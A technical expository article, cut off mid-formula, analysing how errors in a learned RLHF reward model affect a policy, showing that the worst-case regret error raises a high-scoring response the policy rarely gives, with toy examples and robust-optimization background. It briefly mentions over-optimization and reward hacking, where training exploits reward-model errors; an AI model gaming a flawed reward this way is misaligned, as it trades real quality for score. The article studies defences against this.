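# Why worst-case reward errors fall on high-scoring outputs that a policy rarely produces

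## Learned rewards, their errors, and two measures of the worst case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response numerically. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Developers adopted the method largely because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct example to copy.

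The learned reward is only an estimate of what people want, but training maximizes it. Some errors do little harm because the best response still scores highest, while others lead the model to give an inferior answer nearly every time. To study the worst case, we can fix the total size of the error and find the way of spreading it across responses that does the most damage. The result depends on which responses the model tends to produce and on how we measure damage.

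### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually starts from a model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Developers sample two responses to a prompt and ask a person which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. The record contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, but no numerical score.

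The numbers come from a statistical assumption. The reward model is often a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the learned reward $\hat r$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, then links scores to choices:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores should each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

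The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted choice the same. The learned reward therefore has no natural zero, as Liu and colleagues stress, and a score of 0.9 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### The policy, and one response as one action

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each possible complete response to each prompt.

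Reward models in RLHF score finished responses, so one can ignore the steps of writing and treat a complete response as a single action. Given a prompt, the model picks one of the possible responses and receives one score, which ends the episode. This simplified setting is called a contextual bandit. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use it to analyze reward errors in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and most of the following definitions come from their analysis. They point out that the set of possible responses is finite for a fixed vocabulary and maximum length, though it is astronomically large.

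Number the responses to one prompt from 1 to $n$. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of response $i$ and $\hat r_i$ its learned reward. The expected learned reward is the average score of the responses the model gives:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \hat r_i$$

Training raises this average by sampling responses, scoring them, and changing the model's parameters to make the better-scoring ones more likely. Most versions of RLHF also penalize the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_0$, the model as it was before reward training. This KL penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_i \pi_i \log(\pi_i/\pi_{0,i})$, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. It is meant to keep the model from drifting toward responses that score high because of errors in the reward model.

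The analysis also simplifies by considering one prompt at a time. Wang and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the result if the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt independently. A real language model can't quite do that, because the same parameters shape its responses to every prompt, so the analysis describes only what each prompt would require on its own.

This kind of training no longer relies only on learned rewards. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward the model for passing the check. No such program exists for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and style, so their scores are still estimates.

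### Reward error and the imagined adversary

The true reward, $r^*$, is the quality that the learned reward, $\hat r$, is meant to estimate. People disagree about what makes a response good, so Wang and colleagues define the true reward as an average over the population of users. The reward error on response $i$ is $r^*_i - \hat r_i$. These errors are unknown, so we can't use them to correct the learned reward.

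What one can do is consider candidates. A reward perturbation $\Delta$ is a list of changes, one for each response, and it turns the learned reward $\hat r_i$ into a possible true reward $\hat r_i + \Delta_i$. To keep the candidates within reason, one sets an error budget $\delta$ on their total size, ignoring signs:

$$\|\Delta\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\Delta_i| \le \delta$$

The budget limits the total error for one prompt but not which responses it affects. With a budget of 0.5, a perturbation may add 0.5 to the reward of one response, subtract 0.125 from each of four, or use only part of the budget. A perturbation that changes the rewards of only one or a few responses is sparse.

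Choosing the error budget $\delta$ takes some judgment. For a first estimate, Wang and colleagues score a small set of responses with both the learned reward and a stronger reward model, and measure the total disagreement on each prompt. This is a sensible start, but the stronger model has errors of its own, and if the real error exceeds $\delta$, any guarantee computed from it no longer holds.

Finding the most harmful perturbation is easiest to picture as a game in which one player commits to a policy and an adversary, after inspecting it, picks the perturbation within the budget that hurts it most. The same device is used in control theory and economics. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) adds a "malevolent second agent" to a decision problem so that the decision maker has to explore how fragile a rule is when the model behind it is slightly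 off. QuantEcon's lecture on the same theory, *Robustness*, describes this opponent as imaginary. Its purpose is to provide a bound. A policy does at least as well against every other perturbation in the set as it does against the worst one, and if the budget is large enough, the set includes the real error.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) restrains the adversary with a penalty instead of a fixed budget. The adversary may replace the believed distribution of a response's reward with a more pessimistic one, but it incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two. A high penalty rate keeps the adversary near the original belief, and a low one allows almost any distortion. The advantage of a fixed budget is that its consequences can be worked out by hand.

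### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

"Hurts it most" can mean two things. The simpler is that the policy ends up with a low reward. The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest expected reward it can get under any allowed perturbation:

$$V(\pi) = \min_{\|\Delta\|_1 \le \delta} \; \sum_{i} \pi_i(\hat r_i + \Delta_i)$$

The other meaning is that the policy falls far short of what was achievable. Regret is the expected reward of the best policy under a given reward, minus that of the chosen policy under the same reward. With a free choice of probabilities, the best policy is easy to find: an average can never exceed its largest member, so putting all the probability on the top-scoring response is optimal. The worst-case regret is therefore

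$$R(\pi) = \max_{\|\Delta\|_1 \le \delta} \Big( \max_j (\hat r_j + \Delta_j) - \sum_i \pi_i (\hat r_i + \Delta_i) \Big)$$

The perturbation $\Delta$ appears in both terms. The policy under test must be fixed before $\Delta$ is known, but it is compared with a policy chosen with full knowledge of $\Delta$.

Both measures are older than RLHF. Regan and Boutilier (2012) applied them in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* to planning problems in which users cannot put exact numbers on their preferences. They credit the regret criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who they say suggested it without endorsing it. It appeals to them because it counts a policy as doing badly under some reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward. It also guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is 0.2, no alternative can beat it by more than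 0.2 in expected reward, whichever of the allowed rewards is true.

Regret also works for a reward with no natural zero. Adding a constant to every response's reward raises the expected reward of every policy, including the best one, by that constant, so regret doesn't change.

### Four responses

For example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with the learned rewards and probabilities below, and the error budget is 0.5.

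| Response | Learned reward | Probability under the policy | Contribution to expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.036 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The policy's expected learned reward, which is the measure that training uses, is the sum of the last column, 0.956. The most any policy could get is 1.0, by always giving the first response, so this policy's regret is only 0.044 if the learned reward is exactly right.

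Subtracting 0.125 from the reward of every response uses the whole budget and lowers the expected reward to 0.831, but the first response is still the best and the regret is still 0.044. Subtracting 0.3 from only the first response's reward lowers the expected reward further, to 0.686. The second response is now the best at 0.9, and the regret rises to 0.214. An adversary can choose perturbations that lower the expected reward and raise the regret more than either of these.

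The second response in the table scores 0.9, and the first scores 1.0. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that people would prefer the first response in only about 52 or 53 comparisons out of 100. Yet the policy produces the first response 45 times as often as the second. It even produces the third response, which is clearly weaker, three times as often as the second. A response like the second, with a score near the top and very little probability, is called a neglected output.

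Using only four responses is a simplification. In a real model, the probability of any one exact wording can be extremely small, so a figure like 0.90 makes sense mainly for short answers, or if we count all the rewordings of an answer together.

### Two meanings of "rare"

The second response is rare in the sense that the policy $\pi$ seldom produces it. A response can also be rare in the sense that the people who supplied the comparisons seldom saw it. The data distribution $\mu$ describes this second kind of rarity, since it records how often each response appears in the data used to learn the reward. The two senses are easy to confuse because $\pi$ and $\mu$ start out similar and then diverge.

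*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which people compare responses sampled from the model before reward training. $\mu$ and $\pi$ therefore start out alike, but $\mu$ stays fixed while every training update changes $\pi$. As the policy moves away, its responses look less like the ones the reward model learned from, and the scores become less accurate. This is one account of over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after quality, as people judge it, has stopped improving.

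The table does not show how much data supports each response's score. If the earlier model gave the second response 30% of the time and the first only 1%, people would have judged the second often and the first hardly ever. The score of the second response, which the policy rarely produces, would then be well tested, while the score of the first, which the policy produces most, would rest on almost no evidence. If the two percentages were swapped, the reverse would be true, but every number in the table would stay the same.

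The error budget doesn't reflect this distinction either. An error of 0.5 counts the same against the budget whether people compared the response a thousand times or never saw it. A worst case computed this way therefore identifies the response where an error would do the most harm, though an error there may be quite unlikely. Accounting for how likely the error is requires $\mu$.

Moving 0.10 of probability from the first response to the second lowers the expected learned reward by only 0.01, from 0.956 to 0.946. If the learned reward is right, this small loss brings no benefit. But if the learned reward is slightly wrong, the second response may be the best of the four, and the policy currently gives it only one time in fifty.

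## Why the most damaging error raises one neglected output

With an error budget of 0.5, the perturbation that gives this policy the most regret adds the whole 0.5 to the second response's reward. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that when the budget limits the total size of the errors, an adversary can always maximize regret by raising the reward of a single response, which can be found with a short formula.

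Regret is the expected reward of the best alternative minus that of the policy. Suppose the best alternative is to give response $i$ every time. An error that adds 0.01 to the reward of response $i$ raises the alternative's expected reward by 0.01. It raises the policy's by only $0.01\pi_i$, because the policy gives that response a fraction $\pi_i$ of the time, so regret grows by $0.01(1-\pi_i)$. If the adversary instead subtracts 0.01 from the reward of another response $j$, the policy's expected reward falls by $0.01\pi_j$. The alternative's stays the same because it never gives response $j$, so regret grows by $0.01\pi_j$.

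Probabilities sum to 1, so $\pi_j$ is at most $1-\pi_i$. Raising the response that the policy should have given therefore does at least as much harm as lowering one that it does give. In our example, if the policy should have given the second response, each unit of error that raises that response adds 0.98 to regret, while a unit that lowers the first response, which the policy gives 90% of the time, adds 0.90.

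### Deriving the formula

This reasoning took the best alternative as known, but it depends on the perturbation. Wang and colleagues' proof deals with both at once.

The possible policies for one prompt form a geometric shape called a simplex. Each of its $n$ corners is a policy that always gives the same response, and every other policy is a mixture of the corners. With four responses the shape is a tetrahedron. Write $\beta$ for the alternative policy, which can be any point of the simplex. The worst-case regret of $\pi$ is then

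$$R(\pi) = \max_{\|\Delta\|_1 \le \delta} \; \max_{\beta} \; \sum_i (\beta_i - \pi_i)(\hat r_i + \Delta_i)$$

The adversary chooses $\Delta$ to make regret large, and the best alternative is by definition the $\beta$ that makes it largest. Since both operations are maximizations, we can swap them without changing the result. (A maximum and a minimum can't be swapped so freely in general.) After the swap, the adversary picks $\Delta$ with the alternative already fixed:

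$$R(\pi) = \max_{\beta} \Big\{ \sum_i (\beta_i - \pi_i)\hat r_i + \max_{\|\Delta\|_1 \le \delta} \sum_i (\beta_i - \pi_i)\Delta_i \Big\}$$

By Hölder's inequality, a sum of products is at most the sum of the absolute values in one list times the largest absolute value in the other. The absolute values of $\Delta$ sum to at most $\delta$, so the inner maximum is at most $\delta \max_i |\beta_i - \pi_i|$. The adversary can reach this bound by changing the reward of only one response, the one where the two policies' probabilities differ most. It raises that reward by $\delta$ if the alternative policy $\beta$ gives the response more often than $\pi$ does, and lowers it by $\delta$ if $\pi$ gives it more often.

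The largest absolute entry is the dual norm of the sum of absolute entries. Every way of measuring the size of an error has a dual norm, which gives the most that an error of size 1 can add to the gap between two given policies.

To find the worst alternative, we now maximize a linear function of $\beta$ plus a multiple of the distance between $\beta$ and $\pi$. This expression is convex, meaning that its graph along any straight line is straight or curves upward, so on any line segment it is largest at one of the ends. Its maximum over the simplex is therefore reached at a corner, and we need to check only the $n$ alternatives that always give one response.

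At the corner for response $i$, the difference between the policies is $1-\pi_i$ on that response and $-\pi_j$ on every other response $j$. The largest of these in size is $1-\pi_i$. Substituting it gives

$$R(\pi) = \max_i \Big\{ \hat r_i - \sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j + \delta(1-\pi_i) \Big\} = \delta + \max_i \big(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i\big) - \sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j$$

The budget $\delta$ and the policy's expected learned reward are the same for every response, so the adversary targets the response with the largest index $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$. This index increases with the response's score $\hat r_i$ and decreases with its probability $\pi_i$.

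### Which response has the highest index

The table applies the formula to the four responses, again with a budget of 0.5. The last column shows the policy's regret if the adversary adds the whole budget to that row's response.

| Response | Learned reward | Probability | Index | Regret if its reward rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.094 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.434 |
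| Third | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.114 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.034 |

The second response has the highest index. Raising its reward to 1.4 makes it by far the best response, but the policy gives it so rarely that the policy's expected reward rises by only 0.01, to 0.966. The regret is then $1.4 - 0.966 = 0.434$, about ten times the policy's regret of 0.044 when the learned reward is right.

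Raising the first response increases the best answer's value to 1.5, but the policy already gives that answer 90% of the time, so it gets 0.45 of the extra 0.5 and regret rises by only 0.05. The fourth response is as rare as the second, but low probability alone isn't enough to make it a target. Raising it to 0.6 still leaves it well below the first, so the best policy doesn't change, and regret falls slightly because the policy sometimes produces it.

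How far below the top can a target score? Compare any response $i$ with the top-scoring response, which we number 1. Response $i$ has the higher index only if

$$\hat r_1 - \hat r_i < \delta(\pi_1 - \pi_i)$$

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a response that scores more than $\delta$ below the top can never be the target. "Near the top" therefore means within the error budget, $\delta$. The third response, 0.4 below the top, is within this budget, and its index is slightly higher than the first response's.

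By the same inequality, the policy's neglect of the second response matters only when the error budget is large enough. The two responses differ by 0.1 in score and 0.88 in probability, so raising the second response's score does more damage than raising the first's only if the budget exceeds about 0.114. With a budget of 0.1, the worst error raises the first response's score, and regret can't exceed 0.054. Someone who trusts the learned reward to within 0.1 therefore has little reason to worry about this policy.

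The proposition shows that raising the reward of one response achieves the worst case, but other perturbations can come close. Lowering the first response's reward by 0.5 produces a regret of 0.394, because the policy then gives a poor answer 90% of the time while the second response, still at 0.9, has become the best. This is 0.04 less than the regret from raising the second response, a difference equal to the budget times the 0.08 probability of the third and fourth responses. If the policy gave only the first two responses, both changes would produce the same regret. In both cases, the regret arises because the policy rarely gives the second response. An adversary trying only to reduce the policy's own reward would gain nothing by raising the reward of any response.

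### When the top-scoring response is the neglected one

So far the policy has favored the response with the highest learned reward, but training doesn't always achieve this. Suppose the policy gives the second response 90% of the time and the first only 2%, with the other two unchanged. Its expected learned reward is 0.868. The indices become 0.99, 0.45, 0.57 and 0.09, so the target is now the first response. Raising that response's true reward to 1.5 produces a regret of 0.622, of which 0.132 would remain even if the learned reward were exactly right.

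If the top-scoring response has the lowest probability, or is tied for the lowest, the worst-case error raises its score whatever the budget. The policy is then already making a mistake according to the learned reward, and the upward error makes that mistake worse. In the original example, by contrast, the policy was nearly optimal under the learned reward and was vulnerable because it gave so little probability to a close runner-up.

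In a real language model, the formula's result depends on what counts as one response. Suppose the first response is an answer with 90 different wordings, each with a score of 1.0 and a probability of 0.01. If each wording counts as a separate response, its index is 0.995, higher than the second response's 0.89. The formula then selects one wording of the policy's most probable answer, on the assumption that the reward model might underrate this wording by 0.5 and score the other 89 correctly. For most questions, that is a strange error to plan for, because a reward model that underrates an answer will probably underrate most of its wordings.

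The formula is more informative when the error budget applies to whole groups of rewordings, because for exact texts the term $\delta\pi_i$ is nearly zero and the target is just the text with the highest score.

### Errors that affect every response

The adversary concentrates the error on one response because the budget limits only the total error. We have no strong reason to think that real reward errors are so concentrated, since a reward model may be slightly wrong about everything. We can test how much the result depends on limiting only the total by changing the budget.

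Suppose that each response's reward can be wrong by at most 0.25 in either direction, with no limit on the total error. The adversary can now change every reward by the full 0.25. The most harmful perturbation raises the second response's reward to 1.15 and lowers the others to 0.75, 0.35 and −0.15. The policy's expected reward drops to 0.716, and its regret is $1.15 - 0.716 = 0.434$.

This is exactly the worst-case regret under a total budget of 0.5, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change regret. Adding 0.25 to all four perturbed rewards gives the sparse perturbation, in which the first, third and fourth rewards keep their learned values and the second is 0.5 above its own.

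Wang and colleagues prove the general statement. If $\delta$ is a cap on each single error instead of a limit on their sum, the worst-case regret is

$$2\delta + \max_i \big(\hat r_i - 2\delta\pi_i\big) - \sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j$$

This is the earlier formula with the budget doubled. The most damaging error again falls on a high-scoring response to which the policy gives little probability. Any policy that minimizes worst-case regret under one kind of budget also minimizes it under the other, once the budget's size is adjusted.

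The adjustment is easy to get wrong when errors are widespread. A cap of 0.25 is equivalent to a total budget of 0.5 whether there are four responses or a thousand. But if a reward model is off by 0.25 on each of a thousand responses, its errors add up to 250. Using that sum as the total budget would mean guarding against a single response being underrated by 250 points, which greatly overstates the danger to the policy. It therefore helps to know whether the errors are concentrated before choosing $\delta$.

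The $\ell_p$ norms give a family of budgets between the total and the cap. The most familiar is the Euclidean length, $p = 2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. It counts one large error as more than several small ones with the same total. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the worst perturbation in the example raises the second response by about 0.37, lowers the first by about 0.34, and barely changes the other two. The regret is about 0.61, which is higher than before because a Euclidean budget of 0.5 allows every perturbation that a total budget of 0.5 allows, as well as others.

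For these budgets, the general form of Wang and colleagues' proposition is

$$R(\pi) = \max_i \Big\{ \hat r_i - \sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j + \delta\,\|e_i - \pi\|_{*} \Big\}$$

Here $e_i$ is the policy that always gives response $i$, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm of whichever norm defines the budget. The last term measures how far the actual policy is from always giving response $i$. This distance depends only on the response's own probability, and is $1-\pi_i$ under a total budget and $2(1-\pi_i)$ under a cap.

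For the norms in between, when there are three or more responses, a response's score and probability no longer determine how damaging a target it is. Take a response with probability 0.1 among four. If the policy puts the remaining 0.9 on one other response, the Euclidean distance is about 1.27. If it gives each of the three others 0.3, the distance is about 1.04. The response is a more damaging target in one case than in the other, even though its score and probability are the same. To find the most damaging target, we would also have to know how the policy distributes probability over the other responses.

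Training uses only a small sample of responses. Wang and colleagues choose the total budget largely because it lets them compute each sampled response's index from its own score and probability. This is a good reason to choose a method, but it isn't evidence that real errors are sparse.

Whether the worst error is sparse depends on the shape of the budget. Neglect is dangerous under every budget in the family, because regret compares the policy with one that always gives the target response. The less often the policy gives that response, the more an upward error in its reward adds to regret.

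### Budgets and dual norms in robust optimization

Most of these steps come from robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics for making decisions that guard against the worst case in a set of possible errors, without needing their probabilities. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) traces how the field came to use an error budget. Soyster's original model protected a decision against every uncertain number being wrong at once, which made decisions very cautious. In 2004, Bertsimas and Sim gave each number its own range of error but set a budget, $\Gamma$, on how many could deviate. The resulting problem is still a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers routinely solve at large scale.

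Such a budget combines the two kinds discussed above. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) defines the classical version as the set of errors that satisfy both a limit on the total and a cap on each error, and lists uses from inventory planning to vehicle routing. If at most two of the four responses' rewards are wrong, each by at most 0.25, the adversary can't put all the error on the second response. The worst perturbation raises that response's reward by 0.25 and lowers the first's by the same amount. Regret is then 0.414, slightly less than the 0.434 under a total budget of 0.5. This may be the most believable budget for a reward model, because it allows a few substantial errors but no enormous ones.

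Bertsimas and Sim also showed why protecting against a few errors can be enough. If $J$ uncertain numbers have independent errors, each as likely to be positive as negative, then a decision protected against any $\Gamma$ of these errors violates its constraint with probability at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2J)}$. With 100 uncertain numbers, protection against 30 errors limits that probability to about 1%. A reward model's errors probably aren't independent. A model that overrates long answers will tend to overrate all of them, so its errors add up instead of canceling out.

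The use of dual norms also has a precedent. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a theorem that protecting a linear constraint against errors up to a given size is the same as adding a penalty equal to that size times a dual norm of the decision. Limiting the total error or the largest error keeps the problem linear, while a Euclidean limit makes it somewhat harder. Regret compares two policies, so in the reward setting the penalty applies to the difference between them.

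### Why regret is usually hard to compute and here is not

The regret criterion entered linear programming later than it did statistics. *Minimax regret solution to linear programming problems with an interval objective function* (1995) applied it to problems where each coefficient of the objective could lie anywhere in an interval. In *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming*, Averbakh and Lebedev (2005) proved that finding the decision with the least worst-case regret in such problems is strongly NP-hard. No known method solves every large problem of this type in a reasonable time, even if all the numbers are small.

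Putting each coefficient in an interval amounts to capping each error separately, which took only a few lines of arithmetic for the four responses. A linear program can be much harder because a modest list of constraints can define a set of decisions with exponentially many corners. Regret is convex in the alternative, so its maximum is at one of those corners, but there may be far too many to check. The set of policies for one prompt has only one corner per response.

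Bitar (2024) makes the same distinction in *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization*. Computing how far a decision is from the farthest possible alternative is NP-hard in general, but simple if one can list the corners. Averbakh (2004), in *Minmax regret linear resource allocation problems*, had already found efficient methods for dividing a resource among uses with uncertain returns. Dividing one unit of probability among responses is much the same problem.

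### Why the target must score near the top

Bitar's work belongs to a line of research in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution over the uncertain numbers instead of a single value for each. The budget limits the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and the one the decision maker believes in. That distance is the average amount the numbers have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

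*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of regret. Ex-post regret compares a decision with the best one that could be made after the uncertain numbers are known, so the best choice can differ each time. Ex-ante regret compares the same decision with the best single decision for someone who knows the distribution but not the outcome.

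The choice between them changes which responses are vulnerable to the worst-case error. Bitar uses ex-post regret and proves that its worst case equals the expected regret under the believed distribution, plus the budget times the distance to the farthest alternative. We apply this to the four responses, using the learned reward as the believed value and measuring the size of an error by its total. The farthest alternative is to always give the response with the lowest probability, whatever its score. The second and fourth responses tie at a probability of 0.02, so the worst-case regret is $0.044 + 0.5 \times 0.98 = 0.534$. The fourth response, with its score of 0.1, is therefore as dangerous as the second.

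The adversary achieves this with a very large but very unlikely error. If the fourth response has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 500 points more than its score, the average error is only 0.5. The ex-post ideal gives the fourth response on those occasions, because its poor score makes almost no difference next to 500 points, and gives the first response otherwise.

Wang and colleagues also allow the adversary to choose a distribution over rewards, but they use ex-ante regret. They prove that this regret depends only on the average reward of each response, and that the limit on the distribution becomes the same limit on how much these averages can change. The one-in-a-thousand error raises the fourth response's average reward to 0.6. Someone who had to commit to one policy would still give the first response, so the error does no harm. A target therefore has to score near the top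 only when policies are compared by their average rewards.

That comparison seems right for a reward defined as an average over users. The ex-post alternative would compare the policy with a model that knew each user's taste before answering, which would test personalization more than the learned reward.

Fiechtner and Blanchet illustrate ex-ante regret with a newspaper seller who buys copies at 0.1, sells them at 2, and expects demand to average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. If that forecast is right, the best order is about 117 copies. If the forecast may be somewhat wrong, the seller's worst-case regret from that order is 6.04, and ordering about 125 copies reduces it to 3.07. The larger order lowers the worst-case profit by less than 1, from about 167.4 to 166.6. Each unsold copy loses the seller only 0.1, while each missed sale forgoes a profit of 1.9. A response that a policy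 almost never gives is like a copy the seller didn't stock. If people turn out to want it, the policy misses nearly all of the benefit.

Ex-ante regret isn't always this easy to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that evaluating it is NP-hard when the loss is the largest of several linear functions of the uncertain numbers, even though the ordinary worst-case loss is tractable for the same problems. The formula in the reward problem requires only one comparison per response because each policy's expected reward is a single linear function of the uncertain rewards.

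A language model can write too many texts to compare them all, even at one comparison per response. The formula identifies the target if the full list of scores and probabilities is available, but training provides only sampled responses, and the policy rarely produces the target.

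## Worst-case value and worst-case regret expose different outputs

Cutting a response's reward lowers the policy's expected reward in proportion to that response's probability. An adversary who only wants the policy to get a low reward therefore uses the whole budget on the response that the policy gives most often. In the example, the first response's reward drops from 1.0 to 0.5, and the policy's expected reward falls from 0.956 to 0.506. Taking the same 0.5 off the second response, which the policy rarely gives, would lower the expected reward by only 0.01.

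Under a total budget, the worst-case value of any policy is therefore

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i$$

The regret adversary's index combines a response's score with its probability. The penalty here, $\delta \max_i \pi_i$, depends on the largest probability and not on any scores.

As before, the adversary's target depends on what counts as one response. Suppose again that the first answer has 90 wordings with a probability of 0.01 each, while the other three answers have one wording each. The most probable single text is then the third response, at 0.06, and the worst error lowers the policy's expected reward by only 0.03, rather than halving it. A value adversary with a total budget can do little harm to any model that phrases its answers in many ways, unless the budget applies to whole groups of rewordings.

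### The best reply to a value adversary

The policy with the highest worst-case value has to balance a high expected score against a low maximum probability. Wang and colleagues prove that splitting probability equally over the top $k$ responses, for some $k$, always achieves this value. If no response may have a probability above some ceiling, the best policy goes down the responses from the highest score, giving each as much probability as the ceiling allows until none is left. Between one equal split and the next, the worst-case value changes linearly with the ceiling, so an equal split is always among the best choices. The best $k$ maximizes the average score of the top $k$ responses minus $\delta/k$.

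With a budget of 0.5, this comes to 0.50 for one response, 0.70 for two, 0.67 for three and 0.53 for all four. The best policy gives the first and second responses half the time each. The table compares it with three other policies, including the one with the lowest worst-case regret, which gives the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%.

| Policy | First / second response | Expected learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
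|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example policy | 0.90 / 0.02 | 0.956 | 0.506 | 0.434 |
| Always the first | 1.00 / 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Least worst-case regret | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.960 | 0.660 | 0.240 |
| Highest worst-case value | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

Both robust policies give the second response far more often than the example policy does. A different error is the most harmful under each measure, but the remedies here are similar. A value-robust policy uses the second response to halve the loss a single error can cause, whereas a regret-robust policy uses it because it might be the best response.

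Worst-case value and worst-case regret favor hedging for different reasons, so a change in the form of the error budget affects them differently. Suppose each reward can be wrong by at most 0.25, with no limit on the total. The value adversary then lowers every reward by 0.25, so every policy loses exactly 0.25 and hedging gains nothing. The policy with the highest worst-case value gives the first response every time. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret still hedges, exactly as much as it does under a total budget of 0.5. Anyone who hedges to improve worst-case value therefore needs to be fairly sure that reward errors are concentrated on a few responses.

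### The adversary inside a KL penalty

Many RLHF runs already include a value adversary, although nobody put it there on purpose. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that an objective with a KL penalty is equal to a worst-case value over a particular set of reward perturbations. For one prompt,

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \lambda \sum_i \pi_i \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{0,i}} \;=\; \min_{\Delta} \sum_i \pi_i(\hat r_i + \Delta_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_{0,i}\, e^{-\Delta_i/\lambda} \le 1$$

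and the perturbation that achieves the minimum is

$$\Delta_i = -\lambda \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{0,i}}$$

The adversary lowers the reward of each response that the policy gives more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of each response that the policy gives less often. This guarantees that, under any perturbation in the set, the policy's expected reward is at least as high as its penalized objective.

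The next table uses $\lambda = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each of the four responses 25% of the time. It shows the worst perturbation for the example policy and for the policy that does best under the penalty (with probabilities of about 0.34, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.14).

| Response | Learned reward | Change for the example policy | Change for the best penalized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | −1.28 | −0.29 |
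| Second | 0.9 | +2.53 | −0.19 |
| Third | 0.6 | +1.43 | +0.11 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | +2.53 | +0.61 |

For the example policy, the second response's reward rises by 2.53. Here the adversary raises it only to offset a cut elsewhere under the constraint, whereas the regret adversary raises a neglected output's reward as the attack itself. The constraint requires the average of $e^{-\Delta_i/\lambda}$ over the reference policy to be at most 1. That quantity is 1 for a response whose reward stays the same, more than 1 for a cut and less than 1 for an increase. If the adversary left the other three rewards unchanged, it couldn't cut the first at all, and even if it raised them without limit, it could cut the first by at most 1.39.

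Reward increases offset the adversary's cut least when they fall on responses that the policy rarely gives. Together, the increases add back only 0.19 to the policy's expected reward, while the cut to the first response removes 1.15, leaving the expected reward at about −0.01.

The formula for the perturbation doesn't contain the learned reward, so the fourth response, which scores 0.1, gains as much as the second. For the best penalized policy, the second response's reward falls, and the worst response gets the largest increase. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. One step from the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward the goal and raises the reward for moving toward the water.

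The KL adversary also doesn't penalize a low probability that the policy inherits from the reference policy, because the penalty guards against movement away from the reference, whether a response becomes more or less likely. If the reference policy had also given the second response only 2% of the time, the adversary wouldn't change that response's reward. If the two policies were identical, the adversary couldn't lower the expected reward, and the penalized objective would be the full 0.956.

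Wang and colleagues call KL control a last-resort hedge because it limits how far the policy can move but doesn't repair the learned reward. The equivalence makes this objection less clear-cut, since optimizing with the penalty is the same as optimizing against a modified reward. A better objection is that the modification doesn't depend on where the learned reward is likely to be wrong, except insofar as distance from the reference policy indicates it.

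### Recent value-robust methods

Researchers have tried to give the adversary a more believable set of errors. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a known correlation $\rho$ with the learned reward, measured on the behavior of the reference policy. The adversary may pick any reward with that correlation, provided that its mean and standard deviation under the reference policy keep fixed values. For a single prompt, with the learned reward rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the worst-case improvement over that policy is

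$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - m^2}$$

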